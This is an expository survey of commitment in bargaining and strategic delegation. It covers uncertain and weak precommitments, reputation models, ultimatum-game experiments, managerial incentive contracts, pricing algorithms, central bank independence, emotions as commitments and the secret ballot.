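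Vincent Crawford published the first formal model of Schelling's argument in 1982. In it, the players do not know in advance what retreating would cost them. Both make a demand at the same time. If the demands conflict, each privately learns whether retreating would cost nothing or cost more than the whole prize, then decides whether to stick to the demand. They reach an impasse if both stick. Dutta studied a version in which, if both retreat, each takes what the other offered and they share the rest. If the chance of a prohibitive cost is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of impasse.

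When players may be unable to retreat from their demands, asking for more than half can be better than asking for half. Suppose two players are dividing 10 units, each plans to ask for 5, and each has a 10% chance of being unable to retreat. If player 1 asks for 5.5 instead, each player will retreat when free to, because holding out for the last half unit could lose the whole deal. Player 1 then gets 5.25 if both can retreat (81% of the time), 5.5 if only player 2 can (9%), 5 if only player 1 can (9%) and nothing if neither can (1%). The average is about 5.20, compared with 5 from asking for half.

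In Crawford's model and in Ellingsen and Miettinen's, a larger demand does not make the other side less able to retreat. Dutta showed that this assumption matters a great deal. Suppose two players are dividing 10, and player 2's cost of retreating is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 10. If player 1 demands 6, player 2 can keep 4 by giving way, and has a 40% chance of finding that worthwhile. If player 1 demands 9, the chance is 10%. A larger demand therefore strengthens the opponent's commitment. Dutta assumed that both players learn each other's costs almost exactly before deciding whether to retreat. They then avoid an impasse if both face the same cost, or if their costs are independent and tend to be at least as high as in this example.

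Dutta's example is the 2011 campaign for an anti-corruption bill led by the Indian activist Anna Hazare. When Hazare and the government made incompatible demands, nobody knew which side the public would take. The movement then won so much support that Hazare could not retreat without losing much of his credibility. The government, which had less to lose by retreating, saw this from the rallies and opinion polls and backed down. Leaders who make public threats in an international crisis also learn only afterwards how much a retreat would hurt them.

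Dutta, in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, later developed a fuller theory based on costly concessions. In this theory, negotiators who know each other well, and so would renegotiate any wasteful plan, agree at once. As concessions become very costly, only one division of the prize remains possible.

### Commitments that rarely hold

In May 2015 the Greek prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, declared that his government would not back down on pensions and labour rules in talks with its creditors. In July he signed a preliminary agreement that broke almost all of these "red lines" in return for a rescue package of €86 billion. In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur tries to explain why negotiators make such announcements when few observers expect them to hold.

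In Tatur's model, each side announces a proposal and tries to commit to it, but the attempt succeeds with only a small probability, and the other side cannot see whether it did. A negotiator whose attempt has failed can still insist on the proposal or compromise. If both compromise, they settle midway between the two proposals.

Suppose two players are dividing a prize of 10, and each player's attempt to commit to a demand succeeds 5% of the time. If both compromise, they settle at the midpoint between their demands, so asking for more helps a player as long as the other is still willing to compromise. If both ask for 5.25, a player whose attempt failed expects 4.99 from insisting, which yields nothing if the other is committed. Compromising yields 5 if the other is free and 4.75 if not, which also averages 4.99. If either asked for more, the other would insist. Both therefore ask for 5.25,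 usually settle at 5, and fail to agree one time in 400.

Tatur proved that the result approaches the Nash bargaining solution as attempts at commitment become less likely to hold. If one side's attempts hold more often than the other's, that side still gets a larger share, however small both chances are. Final demands can therefore influence the deal even if nobody expects the speaker to stick to them.

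This fits a familiar pattern in wage talks. In 2015, the German union IG Metall demanded a raise of 5.5%, the employers offered 2.2%, and they settled on 3.4%. But Tatur's model explains the size of the gap between opening proposals less well. In the model, when commitments are weak, these proposals lie close together unless the range of acceptable deals is very wide. Negotiators may also start far apart because they do not know each other's limits, a factor the model leaves out.

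A commitment can also hold at first and then lapse. In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) modelled talks in which both sides bind themselves to incompatible offers and wait until one commitment lapses. Such waiting can explain long strikes that end in a settlement. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the settlement is.

More parties make an impasse more likely if all of them have to agree. Miettinen and Vanberg's *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (2024) models groups whose members can declare the smallest share they will accept in return for their vote, where such declarations hold with a fixed probability. In the related *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, every equilibrium is efficient if a majority can decide, but there is always an inefficient equilibrium under a unanimity rule. This makes sense because a majority can leave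 out a member who asks for too much, whereas a group that needs everyone's vote has to wait.

### A reputation for toughness

Schelling noted that negotiators who will meet again can stake their reputations with each other. One may refuse a small concession today because the other would expect more of them tomorrow. In 1978, Reinhard Selten used a game about a chain store to show why this reasoning is harder to justify than it seems.

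Suppose a chain has shops in 20 towns, and in each town in turn a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. The rival gains 1 if the chain shares the market and loses 1 if the chain starts a price war. For the chain, a price war costs 1 more than sharing, while keeping a rival out is worth 2. In the last town, the chain has no rivals left to deter, so it shares the market. The rival in the 19th town knows that a price war there would not deter the last rival, so it expects the chain to share as well. The same reasoning applies back to the first town, so every rival enters and the chain never fights, although it would benefit from a reputation for fighting.

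In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that a little doubt about a chain store's motives can lead it to fight rivals it would otherwise give way to. Suppose each rival thinks there is a 1% chance that the chain enjoys price wars and will always fight. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight early on, because giving way would reveal that it is ordinary.

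The last rival stays out only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the chain enjoys fighting. In the town before, an ordinary chain fights just often enough that a price war raises the last rival's estimate to 50%. If the estimate was 25% beforehand, the chance of a price war in that town must be 50%, because a chain that enjoys fighting always fights and must account for half of all price wars. The rival in that town is then indifferent between entering and staying out, so an estimate of 25% is enough to deter a rival with two towns left. This threshold halves with each additional town. With seven towns left it is about 0.8%, below the 1% estimate that rivals start with. The first 14 rivals therefore stay out, and a 1% doubt is worth at least 28 to an ordinary chain.

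Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul applied this idea to bargaining in 2000. In an invented example, two players divide 10, and each has a 1% chance of being stubborn and refusing any share below 6. Ordinary players can pretend to be stubborn. Each day of delay reduces the value of a deal by 1%.

A player who gives in gets 4. Waiting a day reduces that by 1%, or 0.04, but the player gets 2 more if the opponent gives in first. Players are willing to wait only if the opponent has at least a 2% chance of giving in each day, and in equilibrium both give in at that rate. After about 230 days, anyone still holding out must be truly stubborn. Ordinary players expect only 4, the same as they would get by giving in at once. On average, two ordinary players lose a fifth of the prize to delay.

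Now suppose player 2's chance of being stubborn is only 0.1%. Player 2 would need longer to build the same reputation, and so has to give in immediately 90% of the time. If player 2 does not give in, player 1 raises the estimated chance that player 2 is stubborn to 1%, the same as player 1's own. Player 1's expected payoff is 5.8 and player 2's is still 4, although both are almost certainly ordinary.

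Tatur notes that the advantage of being more likely to be stubborn fades if players can choose their opening demands and both are very unlikely to be stubborn, because the weaker side can ask for a little less. In a model that Shinsuke Kambe published in 1999, a player who is three times as likely as the other to be stubborn ends up with about the same share. Dutta cites a 2002 finding by Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel that stubborn types may make no difference if players have good enough alternatives to a deal.

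Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested the model from Abreu and Gul's *Bargaining and Reputation*. They introduced some players who always stuck to a set demand, and the other participants often imitated them, as the theory predicts. Some participants instead opened with a modest demand that a stubborn opponent would accept. But participants made aggressive demands more often, and held out longer, than the theory predicts. The experimenters set the number of stubborn players, whereas real negotiators have to guess how common such opponents are.

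### Claiming half

People moderate their demands for reasons other than the chance of a breakdown. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, removed all uncertainty about whether commitments hold and found that people still claimed much less than theory predicts. Their 288 participants, students in Jena, played the ultimatum game with 12 euros, except that the proposer still got 2 euros if the responder rejected the offer, so the pair earned 10 euros more by agreeing. Participants kept the same role for 16 rounds and met a new partner each round.

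The ultimatum game was played in three versions. In the ordinary version, the responder set a minimum acceptable offer, which the proposer could not see. In the unilateral version, the responder's minimum was binding, and the proposer saw it before making an offer. In the simultaneous version, both players first committed to a minimum share for themselves without seeing the other's choice.

If players care only about money, a proposer in the ordinary game can keep everything. A responder who alone can commit should claim 10, because the proposer would then get 2 either way. Theory predicts the same result in the simultaneous version, since a proposer who waits can see the responder's minimum and offer exactly that, and so gains nothing by committing. But claiming half is also an equilibrium if each side is sure the other will claim half. The table shows earnings in the last round, estimated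 from a fitted trend, so they can add up to slightly more than 12.

| | Predicted: proposer, responder | Proposer earned | Responder earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody commits | 12, 0 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| Responder commits | 2, 10 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Both commit | 2, 10 | 6.1 | 6.0 |

No responder committed to 10 euros. When only responders could commit, about four in five experienced responders claimed 5 or 6. In the ordinary game, by contrast, about 80% of experienced proposers tried to keep more than half, and seven of them tried to keep 10 or more. When both sides could commit, nearly all players eventually claimed 5 or 6, including the proposers, who had no reason to commit. Commitment raised responders' earnings by more than 2 euros but did not give them the advantage proposers usually have. Chlaß and Miettinen write in their conclusion that responders earned more than proposers when only responders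 could commit, but their comparison over all rounds found no significant difference.

The efficiency results were more surprising. Theory predicts that players always reach a deal, but in the ordinary game they often failed to, and they did not improve with practice. In both versions with commitment, efficiency approached 100% in the late rounds. This may be partly because proposers in those versions could see the minimum that proposers in the ordinary game had to guess. The experiment does not test the models in which uncertain commitments cause impasse, because every commitment was certain to hold. The two sides could still have made incompatible claims, but an equal split of 12 euros gave them an obvious point of agreement, which a union and an employer seldom have.

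In *Pre-commitment in bargaining with endogenous credibility*, Chen, Wang and Zong (2024) let responders choose how binding their commitment was by announcing a minimum offer and a cost they would pay if they accepted less. A responder who demands 6 but would pay only 4 for backing down should accept an offer of 5, since a gain of 1 is better than nothing, so the commitment protects only the first 4 units. According to Chlaß and Miettinen's summary, responders commonly chose partial commitments like this one, although proposers conceded more to fully credible ones. Proposers could commit too, but knowing about that commitment first made no difference to responders. In Chlaß and Miettinen's own experiment, by contrast, responders asked for slightly less when the proposer could also commit.

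Chlaß and Miettinen considered four explanations for the modest claims. One is a simple dislike of unequal payoffs, which can explain why responders reject low offers, but not why responders who could commit claimed so much less than proposers did in the ordinary game. Another is that people make mistakes, but make costly ones less often. This fits the unilateral version but not the simultaneous one, where it wrongly predicts that proposers would commit to less than responders.

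They favoured two other explanations. One is reciprocity, in which people turn spiteful towards someone who has denied them the chance of a fair share. Suppose an offended player counts each euro the other gets as a loss of two thirds of a euro. In the ordinary game, where the proposer has the advantage, a responder will then accept 4 euros but nothing less, so the split is 8–4. When the responder has the advantage, the same degree of spite leads the proposer, who can fall back on 2 euros, to reject any claim above 6, so the split is equal.

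The match is impressive, but Chlaß and Miettinen chose the two-thirds figure to fit their data. It also does not describe everyone. When only responders could commit, about a fifth of them kept claiming more than half, and proposers gradually learned to accept some of these claims.

The other explanation is that people care about having equal freedom to choose. A responder who claims half leaves the proposer some choice, while one who claims 10 leaves almost none. In the ordinary game, responders who reasoned more in terms of equal rights on a test of moral reasoning set higher minimums. This link weakened with experience, and a correlation in one group of students cannot show that such reasoning caused their choices. The two explanations are also hard to tell apart here, because a large claim both offends the other player and takes away their options.

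## Handing the decision to an agent

A negotiator who has increased the penalty for backing down still makes the final decision. Another way to commit is to give that decision to somebody else. Schelling illustrated this with a game in which Column moves first and Row replies. A third party has no move but gains or loses from what the other two do. Each cell gives the payoffs of Row, Column and the third party, in that order.

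| | Column plays I | Column plays II |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays i | 5, 3, 2 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Row plays ii | 0, 4, 1 | 1, 5, 0 |

If Row decides, Row answers I with i and II with ii. Column gets 3 from I and 5 from II, so Column plays II and Row gets 1. Suppose instead that Row irrevocably hands the reply to the third party, and Column sees this. The third party prefers i whatever Column has done, so Column gets 3 from I and only 2 from II, and plays I. Row now gets 5, which is 4 more than before, and Column gets 2 less. Schelling added that Row would still get 3, more than the original 1, if the third party's payoffs were deducted from Row's own.

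An agent with their own stake in the outcome is harder to bribe than one who only draws a fee. Suppose Column plays II anyway and Row asks the third party to switch to ii. If the third party has their own stake, the switch gains Row 1 and loses the third party 1, so Row can't profit from a bribe. But if Row pays the third party, Row also saves the 1 that the third party loses. Their combined payoff is then 0 after i and 1 after ii, so both can gain by cancelling the agreement, and a Column who expects this plays II.

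In one of Schelling's examples, from the Korean War, South Korean troops who had been given access to the prisoner-of-war camps released prisoners on their own, which freed the United States from an awkward decision. Agents can make both threats and promises believable. Schelling had heard that businesses in countries without a strong tradition of commercial honesty chose a few directors from cultures known for it.

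### Managers who sell too much

John Vickers applied Schelling's idea to companies in *Delegation and the theory of the firm* (1985). In his example, as in the chain-store game, an incumbent run for profit would share the market with a newcomer, so its threat of a price war isn't credible. A manager who cares about market share might fight anyway. If the newcomer knows this, it stays out, and the owner earns more than if the firm were run for profit.

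Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, worked out what pay formula owners would choose. Each owner first sets a manager's bonus, which rises with a weighted average of profit and sales revenue. The managers then learn each other's formulas, observe the state of the market and choose how much to sell. Revenue leaves out costs, so a manager with a weight of 0.7 on profit behaves as if each unit cost 70% of its actual cost.

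The market from the DuPont section, now with two established firms, shows the effect. The price is 100 minus total output, and each unit costs 40. The weights below follow from Fershtman and Judd's formulas.

| | Weight on profit | Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither owner rewards sales | 1 | 20, 20 | 60 | 400, 400 |
| Only firm 1's owner does | 0.625 | 30, 15 | 55 | 450, 225 |
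| Both owners do | 0.7 | 24, 24 | 52 | 288, 288 |

When only firm 1 rewards sales, its manager acts as if a unit cost 25. The rival's manager expects firm 1 to produce more and cuts output to 15. Firm 1's owner has in effect committed to selling 30 units, as a leader in this market would, and the value of commitment is 50. But an owner whose rival rewards sales does better by rewarding them too, so both do it and each earns 112 less than if neither had. Customers gain 352, more than the 224 the two firms lose together. If one firm has lower costs, it also gains market share, which makes production cheaper overall.

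Owners might try to avoid this trap by ordering their managers to sell exactly 20 units. A manager under such an order would not react to an aggressive rival, so the rival's owner would gain nothing by rewarding sales. Fershtman and Judd argued that owners hire managers partly because they cannot foresee demand or costs, and a fixed order would stop the manager from adjusting to them. In their model, owners move back towards rewarding profit alone as the number of competitors grows. With ten firms in this market, the weight on profit would be about 0.87.

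Other pay schemes can reduce profits even more. In the same market, a manager whose bonus depended on the gap between the two firms' profits would sell 30 units whatever the rival did. That would benefit an owner who was alone in using the scheme, but if both used it, the price would fall to 40 and neither firm would earn anything. Fanti, Gori and Sodini, in *The bargaining-sales-delegation game*, found that owners may avoid this kind of competition if managers bargain with them over their contracts. Both owners may then reward profit alone, depending on how similar the firms' products are and how much bargaining power the managers have.

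### Why price competition reverses the result

Prices are usually strategic complements, so a firm that commits to a higher price leads its rivals to raise theirs. Owners therefore want managers who are less eager to make sales. Fershtman and Judd found that owners put a weight above 1 on profit in managers' pay, which penalises sales. Sklivas (1987) independently reached the same conclusions, that delegation brings quantity competition closer to perfect competition and price competition closer to collusion.

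The second constructed market in the DuPont section has no production costs, so basing the manager's bonus on a mix of profit and sales would change nothing. But the owner could get the effect that mix has in a market with costs by deducting a fixed sum from the bonus for every unit sold.

| | Price of A | Price of B | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deductions | 20 | 20 | 400 | 400 |
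| A's owner deducts 15 a unit | 30 | 25 | 450 | 625 |
| Both owners deduct 20 a unit | 40 | 40 | 800 | 800 |

Here delegation helps both firms, while customers pay higher prices. The size of the gain is exaggerated because customers in this market never stop buying when both prices rise, but the gain itself is general. Two owners could therefore raise prices without agreeing to, by publishing how they pay their managers.

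### Pricing software

An owner can also hand the decision to a computer program. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from the five largest online retailers selling them. Two of the retailers could change their prices within an hour, one changed them once a day, and two changed them only early on Sunday mornings. The fastest retailers reacted quickly when slower ones changed theirs. Compared with the fastest retailer, the daily retailer charged about 10% more for the same products and the weekly ones about 30% more.

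Brown and MacKay's explanation is that fast software commits a seller to respond. A slow retailer knows that the fast one will slightly undercut any price it sets, so cutting prices wins few customers. The slow retailer is in effect a price leader and the fast one a follower, so both gain and the fast one gains more. Each firm therefore has a reason to be faster or slower than its rival. They fitted a model to their data and estimated that the software raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, and lowered consumer surplus by 4%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how customers would respond to prices nobody has charged.

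Delegating prices to software also commits a seller to the software's mistakes. On Amazon, one seller's program set the price of a book at 0.9983 times a competitor's price, while the competitor's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each round of updates therefore raised both prices by about 27%, and the book's price reached nearly $24 million.

Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, study a firm whose pricing program is both fast and hard to change. The firm sets a high price and a rule under which the program cuts the price soon after a rival charges less than a target. If the firm could rewrite the rule at any time, it would be tempted to undercut a rival that had met the target. Because it seldom changes the rule, the rival can count on the high price as long as it keeps meeting the target. The firm can earn more than its share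 of what a cartel would make, and customers can be worse off than under a cartel, even though the rival maximizes only its current profit and could never take part in a conspiracy.

The rival does not need to know about the program. In one version, the rival tracks only its own prices and profits and adjusts its price by trial and error. Whenever it tries a lower price, the program cuts its price too, so the rival learns that low prices bring in few customers.

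Some evidence comes from petrol stations. Brown and MacKay cite a German study in which stations that adopted pricing algorithms changed prices more often and charged more. In markets with two stations, however, prices rose only when both had adopted the software, which could also mean that the programs had learned to collude. Another study examined a legal settlement that stopped one petrol retailer from quickly observing its rivals' prices, and concluded that differences in speed raise prices.

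### Secret contracts

Managers can respond to each other's contracts only if they know the terms. Fershtman and Judd argued that owners would want to publish these contracts, and that managers would learn each other's incentives over time anyway. But many contracts are private, and an owner can announce one contract and sign another.

In the quantity market, suppose firm 2 believes that firm 1's manager has a contract to sell aggressively, and so sells only 15 units itself. If the contract is secret, firm 1's owner does better by privately asking the manager to sell 22.5 units instead of 30, which earns about 506 instead of 450. Firm 2 can work this out, so it does not cut back, and the firms sell 20 units and earn 400 each, as if neither owner had an agent. Firm 2 ignores a commitment it cannot check, by the same reasoning as when a signal is slightly unreliable.

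Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, proved a general version of this result, in which unobservable contracts leave the set of Nash equilibrium outcomes unchanged if everyone knows that owner and agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and that some contract solves the ordinary problems of hiring an agent. He also pointed out that these conditions usually fail. Owners write contracts to share risk with managers or to make them work harder, and such terms can change how a manager competes. A rival can reasonably expect these terms, because the owner would want them even without a rival.

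Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, replied that rivals often know whether they are facing an agent, even if they cannot read the contract. In their version of the ultimatum game, player 1 makes either a low offer, which gives player 1 $5 and player 2 $1, or a high offer, which reverses the amounts. Player 2 would accept $1, so player 1 makes the low offer. But player 2 can hire an agent. A "tough" contract pays the agent for rejecting the low offer and accepting the high one, while a "weak" contract pays the agent for accepting either.

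If player 1 could see a tough contract, player 1 would make the high offer. If player 1 sees only that player 2 has hired an agent, there are two kinds of equilibrium. In one, player 1 would treat any agent as weak and make the low offer, so player 2 does not hire. In the other, player 2 hires a tough agent and player 1 makes the high offer, which is worthwhile as long as player 1 thinks the agent is at least 80% likely to be tough.

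Koçkesen and Ok argue that only the second makes sense. Paying for a weak agent leaves player 2 worse off than negotiating in person, so player 1 should conclude that anyone who has paid for an agent has chosen a tough one. Hiring an agent is then worthwhile if it costs less than $4 in total. The argument depends on player 1 seeing the hiring as a strategic move, rather than something player 2 did because they were busy or inexperienced.

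Koçkesen and Ok also assumed that the principal (the person who hires the agent) and the agent cannot change the contract later. Without that assumption, hiring a tough agent may not work, because after a low offer player 2 would rather have $1 than nothing and could pay the agent to accept. Schelling's game has the same weakness when Row pays the third party. Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), in *Competing Vertical Structures*, studied contracts that the parties announce publicly but can always renegotiate in secret, with agents who know things their principals do not.

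Such private knowledge can help a contract survive, because a principal cannot easily tell whether an agent who asks for new terms has a good reason. *Commitment without reputation* (Gerratana and Kockesen, 2015) shows which commitments survive when nobody can promise not to renegotiate. If the contracts are public, a player who moves second gets the best result available from a strategy that principal and agent would have no reason to revise together. Other equilibrium results are also possible if the contracts are secret.

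### A hired negotiator

Chaim Fershtman and Uri Gneezy tested delegation in the ultimatum game in 2001, using delegates whose pay the other side could see. According to Chlaß and Miettinen's summary, delegates helped whichever side sent them. A delegate can help a responder because a bonus for rejecting low offers makes a doubtful threat credible. Proposers already have the stronger position, so they must benefit for a different reason. Responders may find it harder to punish an unfair offer when a paid delegate made it, or see less point in doing so.

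The experimenters assigned the delegates, so the result does not show whether people would choose to hire one. Only one side at a time had the advantage, so two tough delegates could not reach an impasse. In a real lawsuit, both sides usually have lawyers, and each has a reason to pick one who dislikes settling.

### The conservative central banker

A government can have the same difficulty with its own citizens. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that the best plan for the future may no longer be the best when the time comes to carry it out, a problem they called time inconsistency. In one of their examples, a government wants to keep people from building houses on a flood plain, so it says it will not pay for flood defences. Once the houses are there, however, it is better to protect them, and people who expect this build there anyway.

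Inflation works similarly. Firms and workers agree wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If inflation turns out higher, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and output rises for a while. A standard simplified model gives the government a loss of ½π² − b(π − expected π), where π is inflation and b is how much the government values the extra output that a point of unexpected inflation brings. The table uses b = 4.

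| Inflation people expect | Actual inflation | Government's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 0% | 4% | −8 |
| 4% | 4% | 8 |
| 4% | 0% | 16 |

When inflation is π, an extra point adds π to the government's loss and brings a benefit of b, whatever people expect. A government free to choose each year therefore sets inflation at b, here 4%. People expect this, so they are not surprised and output does not rise. The government's loss is 8, whereas it would be 0 if it could commit to zero inflation. Announcing zero is not enough, because if people believed the announcement, the government would have a reason to break its word. Once people expect 4%, delivering zero is the worst outcome, because wages are then too high and output falls.

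In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed that a government appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, and then leave the banker alone. In this model, a banker who gives inflation four times as much weight as the government does would choose 1% inflation instead of 4%, and one who gives it far more weight would do better still.

The drawback appears when the economy suffers shocks. In a second constructed example, society cares equally about inflation and output, and wants output 2 points above its normal level. Its loss is half the sum of the squared misses on inflation and output. After people agree on wages, a shock raises or lowers output by 2 points, and each point of unexpected inflation adds a point of output.

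| Banker's weight on inflation | Average inflation | Change in output after a bad shock | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as society's | 2% | −1 | 5 |
| Three times society's | 0.67% | −1.5 | 3.47 |
| Cares about nothing else | 0% | −2 | 4 |

The ordinary banker cushions half of each shock but produces too much inflation on average, while the obsessive one produces no inflation but lets every shock through. If shocks were twice as large, the loss would be 10 under the obsessive banker and 8 under the ordinary one. Rogoff concluded that the best choice is a banker between these two.

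Bennett McCallum objected in 1995 that delegation only moves the problem, because a government tempted to inflate is also tempted to overrule or replace its central banker. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chair of the US Federal Reserve, doubted that the temptation was real. He wrote that in his experience Fed officials did not try to push output above its normal level, so they did not need a device to stop them.

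The early evidence seemed to favour independence. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988 and found that those with more independent central banks had much lower inflation, with no sign of worse growth or unemployment. The finding influenced many of the laws that made central banks independent in the 1990s, but it was only a correlation. Adam Posen argued that countries with a powerful financial sector opposed to inflation get both low inflation and an independent bank. When Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron (1997) accounted for other differences between countries, independence explained little of the variation in inflation. If people believed independent banks more readily, those banks should also have been able to bring inflation down with less lost output, but they did not.

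Political pressure is a more direct test, because it can change while the law stays the same. Thomas Drechsel (2024) counted personal contacts between US presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016, and used Richard Nixon's pressure on the chair, Arthur Burns, to tell pressure apart from ordinary meetings. He estimated that half as much pressure as Nixon's, kept up for six months, permanently raises prices by more than 8% without increasing output. This is what the theory predicts for a government without commitment, but the estimate depends heavily on one episode. In Turkey, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who wanted low interest rates, dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021. Annual inflation passed 85% in October 2022, though a worldwide surge in prices contributed.

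The United States then became the main test of how well the law protects a delegate. A president may remove a Federal Reserve governor only "for cause". In August 2025 Donald Trump, who was demanding lower interest rates, became the first president to try to dismiss a governor, Lisa Cook, over allegations about mortgage applications that Cook denied. Cook sued, and the Supreme Court let Cook stay in office while it considered the case. In January 2026 the chair, Jerome Powell, disclosed that the Justice Department had served the Federal Reserve with grand jury subpoenas, and said the threat of prosecution resulted from setting interest rates without following the president's preferences. A fixed term commits the government to very little if a president can find cause in any past document, but a strict reading of "for cause" by judges would make a governor about as hard to sway as Schelling's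 third party.

### Anger and other motives as commitments

Row, the owners and the government all look for someone whose wants differ from their own. A person might get the same benefit without an agent by having different wants. Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions provide this benefit. In one example, a thief covets a $200 briefcase, and taking the thief to court would cost the owner $300 in lost earnings. An owner who cares only about money would let the matter drop, and a thief who knows this steals the briefcase. If the thief knows the owner would be angry enough to go to court anyway, he leaves the briefcase alone, and the owner never loses the $300. Guilt makes promises credible in the same way, because someone who would feel bad about cheating is a safer business partner.

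To work as a commitment, an emotion has to be visible and hard to fake. Frank pointed to blushing and to facial muscles that few people can move at will. If anyone could convincingly fake anger or honesty, nobody would take either seriously. But watching people closely takes effort, which is less worthwhile when more people are honest. Frank therefore expected honest people and cheats to coexist, for much the same reason that players randomise when it costs money to look at an opponent's move. In experiments, Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan found that strangers who had talked for half an hour predicted better than chance who would cooperate with them in a game played for money. Their predictions were still far from reliable. Anger can also be misplaced, and an angry person may sue over a misunderstanding.

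*The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* (Halpern, Heller and Winter, 2023) studies a subtler way of altering motives, in which people treat different outcomes as equally good. A car buyer might find $20,000 just as unacceptable as $22,000 and want only a price near $16,000. A seller who believes this has no reason to offer $20,000. Schelling's house buyer needed a $5,000 bet to give himself a similar motive to refuse a high price.

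Coarse preferences can also support cooperation. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 10, 10 | 0, 11 |
| Player 1 defects | 11, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both players regard any payoff of 10 or more as equally satisfactory, neither has a reason to defect against a cooperator for one more point, so cooperation becomes an equilibrium. A player who went back to caring about the extra point would not gain, because the other would notice and defect too, leaving both with 1.

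Halpern and colleagues found that when both players blur their preferences in this way, each treats the other better than someone with sharp preferences would, so the blurring works as a promise. If only one player blurs their preferences and the choices are strategic substitutes, as in the quantity market, the blurring works as a threat. In games of pure conflict, blurring achieves nothing, because the opponent would lose by respecting it.

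As with managers' contracts, the other side has to know about the preferences. The results hold if each player is likely enough to notice a change in the other's preferences. If players almost never notice, coarse preferences produce no outcomes beyond the ordinary Nash equilibria. Halpern and colleagues suggest that people convey their categories through words such as "fair" and "insulting", and that culture keeps those categories fixed, though seldom perfectly. They mention that people cooperate about 37% of the time in one-off experimental games of this kind. Coarse preferences could explain some of this cooperation, but so could kindness, confusion or habit.

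## The secret ballot and bans on paying ransom

A vote buyer or a kidnapper needs a victim who can comply, and a law can protect victims by taking that ability away. The secret ballot prevents voters from proving how they voted, and a ban on ransom forbids the payment. Schelling noted that England once treated buying off the pirates along its coast as a grave offence. In his 1956 essay, he suggested that the authorities could immediately confine a kidnap victim's friends and relatives, though he admitted this might be impractical. The kidnapper would then have nobody to send a demand to, and a threat is useless against someone who cannot receive it.

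### Why secrecy has to be compulsory

In a hypothetical example, a voter gains 4 from voting for their preferred candidate instead of a rival. The rival's agent either offers the voter 10 to switch or threatens a punishment that would leave the voter 100 worse off. The table shows the voter's payoffs.

| | Voter can prove their vote | Voter cannot prove their vote |
|---|---|---|
| No bribe or threat | 4 | 4 |
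| Bribe of 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Threat of 100 | 0 | 4 |

A voter who can prove their vote will sell it for 10 or give it up to avoid losing 100. If they cannot prove it, neither the bribe nor the punishment can depend on how they vote, so they vote as they like. The agent expects this and therefore offers no bribe and has no reason to make threats.

Secrecy therefore leaves the voter 6 worse off if the agent would have bribed them and 4 better off if the agent would have threatened them. An agent who can make a threat credible will usually prefer it, because a successful threat costs nothing and a bribe costs 10. Secrecy protects voters from intimidation, but it also takes away their power to sell their votes.

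Voluntary secrecy would not protect them, because the agent could threaten to punish anyone who did not show him their ballot. A voter who kept it secret would get 4 − 100 = −96, and one who voted for the rival and showed the ballot would get 0. Schelling therefore stressed that secrecy must be mandatory. He had earlier compared it with the time lock on a bank vault, which protects the staff because they cannot open it for a robber.

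### Chile's landlords and the official ballot

Many officially secret ballots were not secret in practice. In the 19th century, German parties often printed their own ballot papers, and poor voters had to get one from a candidate's agent. In France before 1913, officials could often tell how someone had voted from the thickness, colour or size of the paper. The Australian ballot, first used in 1856, solved these problems by listing every candidate on one official paper.

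Chile adopted such a ballot in May 1958. Before that, a farm worker who wanted to vote Socialist had to ask for the Socialist party's ballot paper. *Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson 2008) uses the change to measure how far landlords had controlled their workers' votes. Many of these workers were inquilinos, permanent labourers who lived on the estate. Landlords could not watch how hard they worked, so they offered better terms than the workers could expect elsewhere and dismissed those who did badly. An inquilino therefore had a lot to lose if dismissed, and the landlord could also tell him how to vote at little extra cost. In the paper's model, a party pays less to buy a worker's vote through the landlord than to buy an independent farmer's vote directly.

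They compared the 1957 and 1965 elections to Congress in 246 municipalities. In 1957, the right-wing parties that landowners traditionally supported won about 6 percentage points more of the vote where the inquilinos' share of the electorate was 14 points higher. By 1965 this link had disappeared. Between the two elections, the right's share of the vote fell by 30 points in municipalities with more inquilinos than the median and by 16 points in the others.

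The 1958 reforms also banned some electoral pacts between parties, and in the 1960s the Christian Democrats won over many rural voters with a programme of reform. Baland and Robinson's result held when they allowed for different trends in each province and for how much land was in large farms. They had no data on how individual workers voted, so they assumed how many inquilinos were registered, and several assumptions gave similar results.

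Land prices also fell by about 26% after the reform in areas where landlords had the most control over workers, according to a follow-up study by Baland and Robinson that Bellemare quotes in *Land and Politics*. Buyers had been paying partly for the votes that came with an estate.

### Turnout and the price of a vote

Aidt and Jensen (2015), in *From Open to Secret Ballot*, studied why a larger group of places adopted the secret ballot. In Western Europe, English-speaking countries elsewhere and the American states, reform tended to come earlier where people were richer, better educated and more likely to live in towns. They argue that richer voters charge more for their votes, so the politicians who benefit from vote buying have less reason to defend open voting.

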